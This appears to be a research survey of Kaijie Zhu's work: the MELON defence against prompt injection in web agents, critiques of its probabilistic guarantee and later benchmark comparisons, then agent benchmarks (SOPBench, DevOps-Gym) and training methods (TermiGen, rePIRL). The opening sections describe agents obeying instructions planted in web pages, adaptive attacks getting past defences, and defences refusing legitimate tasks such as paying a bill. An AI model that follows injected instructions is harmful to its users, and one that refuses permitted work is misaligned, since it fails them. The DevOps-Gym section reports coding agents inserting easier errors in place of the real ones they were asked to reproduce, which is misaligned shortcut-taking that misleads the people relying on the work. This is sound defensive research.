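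Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks, not detection errors. They have a point, because an agent that does whatever a web page says will also obey anyone who can edit the page. But Alice did ask for the tasks on her list, and a defence that refuses to do them has failed her. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same sentence can be an injection or a legitimate command, depending on what the user requested. MELON removes the user's request from the masked run, so a match doesn't show which one the sentence is.

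Later research supports Zhu's view of the risk. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests by how much they let the retrieved content determine what the agent does. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained.

Other defences face the same dilemma. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. An LLM that sees only trusted input decides where the agent may get sensitive details, such as a payee's account number, and a program blocks any tool call that uses such details from elsewhere. ROPE also refuses to pay an electricity bill if the account number appears only in the bill. The difficulty therefore probably lies in the request itself, and a better way of comparing runs probably wouldn't remove it.

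The agent completed 12 fewer tasks with MELON than without it, but MELON raised only nine false alarms. At least three of the lost tasks must therefore have another cause, possibly just variation between runs.

The masked run also doubles the number of LLM calls, which roughly doubles the bill for a developer who pays per call. Running time increases by less, because the two runs can happen at the same time and most of the extra delay comes from the embedding model. Zhu and colleagues consider the cost justified because protecting agents is so important. That is easy to accept for an agent that can transfer money, but for one that handles cheap, low-risk tasks in bulk, it would depend on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, which AgentDojo doesn't measure.

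### The "provable" claim

The title of the ICML version calls MELON a "Provable Defense", though the abstract describes only experiments. The mathematical argument concerns a group of n detectors. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, and the group raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold t. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often an average of independent scores will land on the wrong side of the threshold:

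P(error) ≤ exp(−2n(t − μ)²)

Here μ is the expected score. The bound applies to false alarms if μ is below t for clean data, and to missed attacks if μ is above t for data with an injection.

In the paper's example, the expected scores are 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and there are 100 detectors. The exponent is −2 × 100 × 0.2², or −8, so the chance of either kind of error is at most exp(−8), about 3.4 in 10,000. The paper mistakenly gives 1.8 in 10,000, but this doesn't affect its argument because both figures are very low.

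The assumption of independence is a much bigger problem. Detectors that use the same LLM to read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of scores would make the average of 100 detectors about as variable as the average of nine independent ones, for which the bound is 49%. If all 100 always agreed, they would be no better than one detector, for which the bound is 92%, and that guarantees almost nothing. The version of MELON that the team tested makes one masked run at each step.

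The bound also takes the expected scores as given. An attacker chooses the injected text, and the inequality doesn't rule out text that brings the expected score below the threshold. The formula shows that many independent, reasonably accurate detectors would be very accurate as a group. It doesn't show that MELON's detectors are independent or reasonably accurate, so the case for MELON depends on the experiments.

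### How later studies rate MELON

Researchers working on newer defences have confirmed that MELON can block standard attacks, but they have found a greater loss of utility than Zhu did. In the *ROPE* study, Ma and colleagues tested it against attacks that spread the attacker's task over several steps. With no defence, these attacks succeeded in 71.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. MELON reduced these rates to between 0.0% and 0.4%, but the agents completed only 13.9% to 26.8% of the user's tasks. ROPE stopped every attack, and the agents completed 40.9% to 47.2% of the tasks.

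Ma and colleagues were comparing their own defence, ROPE, with its competitors, so the results should be treated with some caution. But the gap in utility is plausible because ROPE blocks a single tool call, whereas MELON ends the run, which reduces utility considerably when most attacks would otherwise succeed. Attacks against MELON also succeeded more often on every model when the attacker could adapt to the defence.

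AgentDojo's original attacks are now too weak to test some models. Chang and colleagues ran 40 of its office cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model. No attack succeeded, with or without a defence, so these cases cannot show whether MELON adds any protection to that model.

The team then used an LLM to write a new variant of each case. On the variants, MELON did no better than having no defence. CaMeL, a system that separates the planning of a task from the handling of untrusted data, stopped nearly every attack but completed only a little over a quarter of the user's tasks. Forty cases are too few to rank defences that finished close together, but they show that attacks' near-zero success against MELON on the original benchmark doesn't carry over to every kind of injection.

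PromptArmor, a later system with Zhu, Guo and William Wang among its 16 authors, was one of the defences that did better in this test. It uses an LLM to find and remove injected instructions before the agent reads the data, so the agent can continue with the user's task. PromptArmor let through fewer than half as many of the new attacks as MELON did, and the agent still completed 90% of the user's tasks.

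## Benchmarks and training methods for agents at UC Santa Barbara

*MELON* deals with attacks on agents, but agents can also fail without being attacked. An agent might transfer a customer's money without checking who is asking, or fail to build the software it has repaired. Zhu began working on such failures in March 2025, a month after posting *MELON*, and by early 2026 he was training models as well as testing them. He contributed to the SOPBench benchmark, shared first authorship of *DevOps-Gym* and *rePIRL*, and led *TermiGen*.

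### SOPBench: the right outcome by the right procedure

In SOPBench, agents handle customer-service requests under a firm's operating procedures. For example, before booking a driving test, an agent must check that the user is over 16 and eligible for the test, and that the slot is valid. An agent that skips the age check can still reach the right outcome when the user is 30, but it would also book a test for a child.

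Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, the first version of the benchmark, wrote every rule twice, in plain language for the agent and in code for the program that marks it. An agent passes a case only if it meets three conditions:

- It takes no action that the coded rules forbid.
- It leaves the database in the state that the code would have produced.
- It makes the required checks before it acts.

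The last condition detects agents that reach the right answer by guessing. The team also varied the facts behind each request so that an agent should grant it in one case and refuse it in another.

GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 cases in that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%, and Llama 3.1 70B passed 31%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost so much to run that the team tried them only on the healthcare cases. OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of those, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, passed only about 55%.

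The final version has 830 test cases, 70 procedures, and 167 tools across seven customer-service domains, according to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Kaijie Zhu*. Of the 23 models the team tested, reasoning models did best but were still unreliable in the harder domains and when the team added simple adversarial instructions.

In one experiment, the team gave the agents the correct result of every check, and they still failed 12% to 38% of cases. Better ways of finding and checking the rules therefore can't solve the whole problem, because agents sometimes don't act on correct results. A firm that can write its rules as code could use that code to block forbidden tool calls, much as ROPE does against injections, but this wouldn't make an agent take the actions the rules require.

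In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also give more of the work to a program. They turn the procedures into executable pseudo-code, and the program shows the LLM the current part to interpret and carry out. They tested this on six models using SOPBench.

### DevOps-Gym: building, watching and repairing software

DevOps, short for development and operations, covers both writing software and keeping it running, whereas most coding benchmarks cover only the writing. DevOps-Gym has about 700 tasks from more than 30 projects in the programming languages Java and Go. Tang and colleagues divided them into four stages:

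| Stage | The agent's task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and configuration | Repair a failing build or set up a new one | The build runs and the software works as required | 51.85% (28 of 54) |
| Monitoring | Watch a running program and name its fault | The diagnosis is correct | 20.56% (7 of 34) |
| Issue resolving | Fix a reported bug | The repaired code passes every test | 23.87% (74 of 310) |
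| Test generation | Write a test for a reported bug | The test fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code | 13.87% (43 of 310) |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, achieved all four results with the model Claude 4 Sonnet, although another agent, OpenHands, matched it on issue resolving. The software around the model made a big difference, as the coding agent Aider completed only three of the 54 build tasks with the same model.

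On the monitoring tasks, the best agent did no better than random guessing. Tang and colleagues describe a list of five fault types from which the agent picks a diagnosis, so a random guess would be right about 20% of the time. In one example, a file server keeps large downloads in memory and never releases them. The agent can't see the code, so it has to notice that memory use is growing abnormally. In 37% of the failures the team examined, the agent had taken one-off readings instead of monitoring continuously. In another 26%, it had answered without finishing the diagnosis or without monitoring the program at all.

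On issue resolving, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet scored 23.87%, far below its 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of Python tasks. Tang and colleagues think this is because training data contains so much Python, and perhaps because the older benchmark is contaminated. For their own benchmark, they filtered out projects that models seemed to have memorised, and they deleted version histories so that agents couldn't look up the fixes. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much either factor contributes.

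A few other tasks link all four stages, and no agent completed any of them. Some agents did repair a fault they had misidentified, because different faults can look similar in the code.

All the models in the study date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

An expert needed more than ten hours to reproduce and check a single monitoring or build problem for the benchmark. Coding agents helped, but they tended to insert an easier-to-trigger error instead of reproducing the real one.

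### TermiGen: generated tasks and deliberate mistakes

Ten hours per task may be acceptable for a test, but training requires thousands of tasks. TermiGen generates command-line tasks automatically. Zhu and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Sonnet for all the agents in the process:

1. One agent proposes a task in one of 11 categories, such as repairing a build that can't find a software library. A second agent scores the proposal and sends it back if the task would be too hard to set up or check.
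2. Other agents plan the necessary files, write them and write instructions for building a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software.
3. The system tries to build the container. If this fails, an agent reads the error message and corrects the instructions, with up to five attempts.
4. One agent writes tests to decide whether a solution works, and another reviews them and asks for changes until it approves them.

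This produced more than 3,500 containers, all of which build. It is less certain that the tests are good, because the team had no known solutions to try them on. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM inspect 14,601 terminal tasks they had generated, and it judged the tests too weak in 76% of them. TermiGen's review step may have prevented this problem in some of its tasks, although the reviewer was also an LLM.

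Claude then attempted the tasks, and the team recorded each run as training data for a smaller model. Strong models rarely make simple mistakes, so a smaller model trained on their runs sees few examples of how to recover from one. Zhu and colleagues therefore made Claude go wrong on purpose. Before each step, the system chose the type of step at random:

P(deliberate mistake) = 0.2, P(normal step) = 0.8

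A deliberate mistake had to be plausible, such as running a command without the necessary permissions, and a critic agent checked that it would produce an informative error message. At the next normal step, Claude had to diagnose and repair the error. The system decided independently at each step whether to make a mistake, so several could occur in a row. Runs averaged 25.5 turns, including about five deliberate mistakes.

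The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 3,291 runs. They tested it on TerminalBench 1.0, a set of expert-written command-line tasks with a script to check each result. The model's pass rate rose from 4.5% to 31.3%. OpenAI's Codex agent scored 20.0% with o4-mini and 42.8% with GPT-5-Codex.

The team also trained versions with parts of the method removed or with less data:

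| Training data | Runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, smaller sample | 800 | 25.0% |
| Command output invented by an LLM, with no real containers | 800 | 22.5% |
| No deliberate mistakes | 800 | 21.8% |
| Only runs that passed every test | 2,040 | 25.0% |
| Only runs that passed at least half the tests | 2,696 | 26.3% |
| All runs | 3,291 | 31.3% |

The deliberate mistakes added 3.2 points, and real containers added 2.5. The repairs seem to have helped more than the mistakes hurt, although a model could learn to copy both. Neither gain is large compared with the 1.8-point margin that Zhu and colleagues report for their main result.

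Training on failed runs also seemed to help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these runs come from harder tasks and still contain useful repairs. Adding them increased the amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. But training on 2,040 successful runs scored no higher than training on the sample of 800, so quantity was probably not the only reason for the improvement.

In a later study, *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team found contrary evidence. Discarding failed runs made almost no difference on ordinary tasks, but on harder tasks involving two codebases it raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4%, even though it halved the data. Their runs did not include deliberate mistakes followed by repairs, which might explain why the results differ.

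#### Comparison with later terminal agents

Zhu and colleagues reported 31.3% as a record for open-weight models, but it applies only to TerminalBench 1.0. Later teams mostly use versions 2.0 and 2.1, on which the same model scores much lower:

| Model | Starting model | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TermiGen-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| TerminalTraj-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.0% | 28.5% |
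| TMAX-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| Terminal-Universe-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 52.8% | 58.1% |

Most of the gap comes from better starting models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6% on version 2.0 before Wu and colleagues trained it, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 42.7% before the TMAX training. The fairest comparison is with TerminalTraj, which used the same starting model as TermiGen and about 15 times as many training runs. TerminalTraj scored 2.7 points higher on version 2.0 and 7.2 points higher on version 2.1, though they ran in different agent software.

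*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3.5-27B's score on version 2.0 by 14.2 points with 2,852 runs, fewer than TermiGen used.

Ivison and colleagues compared the tasks themselves by training the same 9-billion-parameter model on 13 datasets. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a reward for success. TermiGen's tasks raised the score on version 2.1 from 20.5% to 21.2%, which is within the margin of error, while tasks from Ivison's team raised it to 29.6%. Only one dataset did worse than TermiGen's. The test used TermiGen's tasks but not its recorded runs, so it doesn't measure the value of the deliberate mistakes.

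It isn't clear why TermiGen's tasks did so badly. They are fairly short, taking a strong model 10.8 turns on average in a comparison by Zou and colleagues. But the tasks in another dataset, Endless Terminals, took only 3.9 turns and still produced a score of 28.4% in the TMAX test.

TermiGen appears to have remained a preprint. Ivison and colleagues still cite it as one in a version of their paper that also cites work from September 2026.

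### rePIRL: inferring rewards from expert solutions

rePIRL trains process reward models, the subject of Zhu's Redmond internship. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for maths, a program rewards a correct final answer and nothing else. If a solution goes wrong in the ninth of ten lines, the eight good lines earn nothing. A process reward model also scores the intermediate steps, so those lines can earn credit.

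Researchers can train such a model by paying people to label each step. They can also have a strong model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it succeeds, but this is slow and requires access to that model. Wu and colleagues use only complete solutions written by an expert, without step labels. Their method is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour.

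Two models learn in turn. A student model writes four solutions to each problem. The reward model learns to score the expert's solutions above the student's failed ones, and the student learns to earn higher scores. As the student improves, the reward model has to find subtler differences. Its objective is to maximise:

E_expert[r(τ)] − log E_student[exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)]

Here τ is a solution, r(τ) is its total reward and π(τ) is the probability that the student writes it. The first term favours high rewards for the expert's solutions. The second stops the reward model from giving everything a high score. Calculating the second term exactly would mean covering every possible solution, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from the student's solutions. Dividing by π(τ) corrects for the student writing some solutions much more often than others.

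In practice, the method uses the average reward per token (a word or part of a word) to make the reward harder for the student to exploit. It also treats the student's correct solutions as additional expert examples. It therefore needs no step labels, but it still depends on checking final answers.

The experts' solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved each of 14,000 training problems four times. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks, for students with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters:

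| Training method | 3B maths | 3B coding | 4B maths | 4B coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Copying the expert's solutions | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Rewards for final answers only (RLOO) | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| PRIME, an earlier process reward method | 29.9% | 25.2% | 39.3% | 31.1% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

rePIRL had the highest average in every column, including against the other methods the team tried. Copying the expert made both students worse, although TermiGen had improved its model greatly by copying Claude's runs on a different kind of task.

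The maths gain for the smaller student is less convincing than the average suggests. Wu and colleagues report it as 2.8 points over RLOO, but their results show 1.8. About three quarters of that comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The student solved three of them with rePIRL and one with RLOO. The coding evidence is stronger, especially on LeetCode problems, where rePIRL beat RLOO by 6.1 points with both students.

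Wu and colleagues used the finished reward model on its own to train a new 4-billion-parameter student without checking any final answers, and the student did about as well as one trained with answer checks. The reward model was also better than a majority vote at choosing among several solutions to the AIME problems. Training with the method takes moderately longer, at 13.3 hours for the smaller student on maths compared with 9 for RLOO. Wu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to agents, which they list as future work along with larger models.
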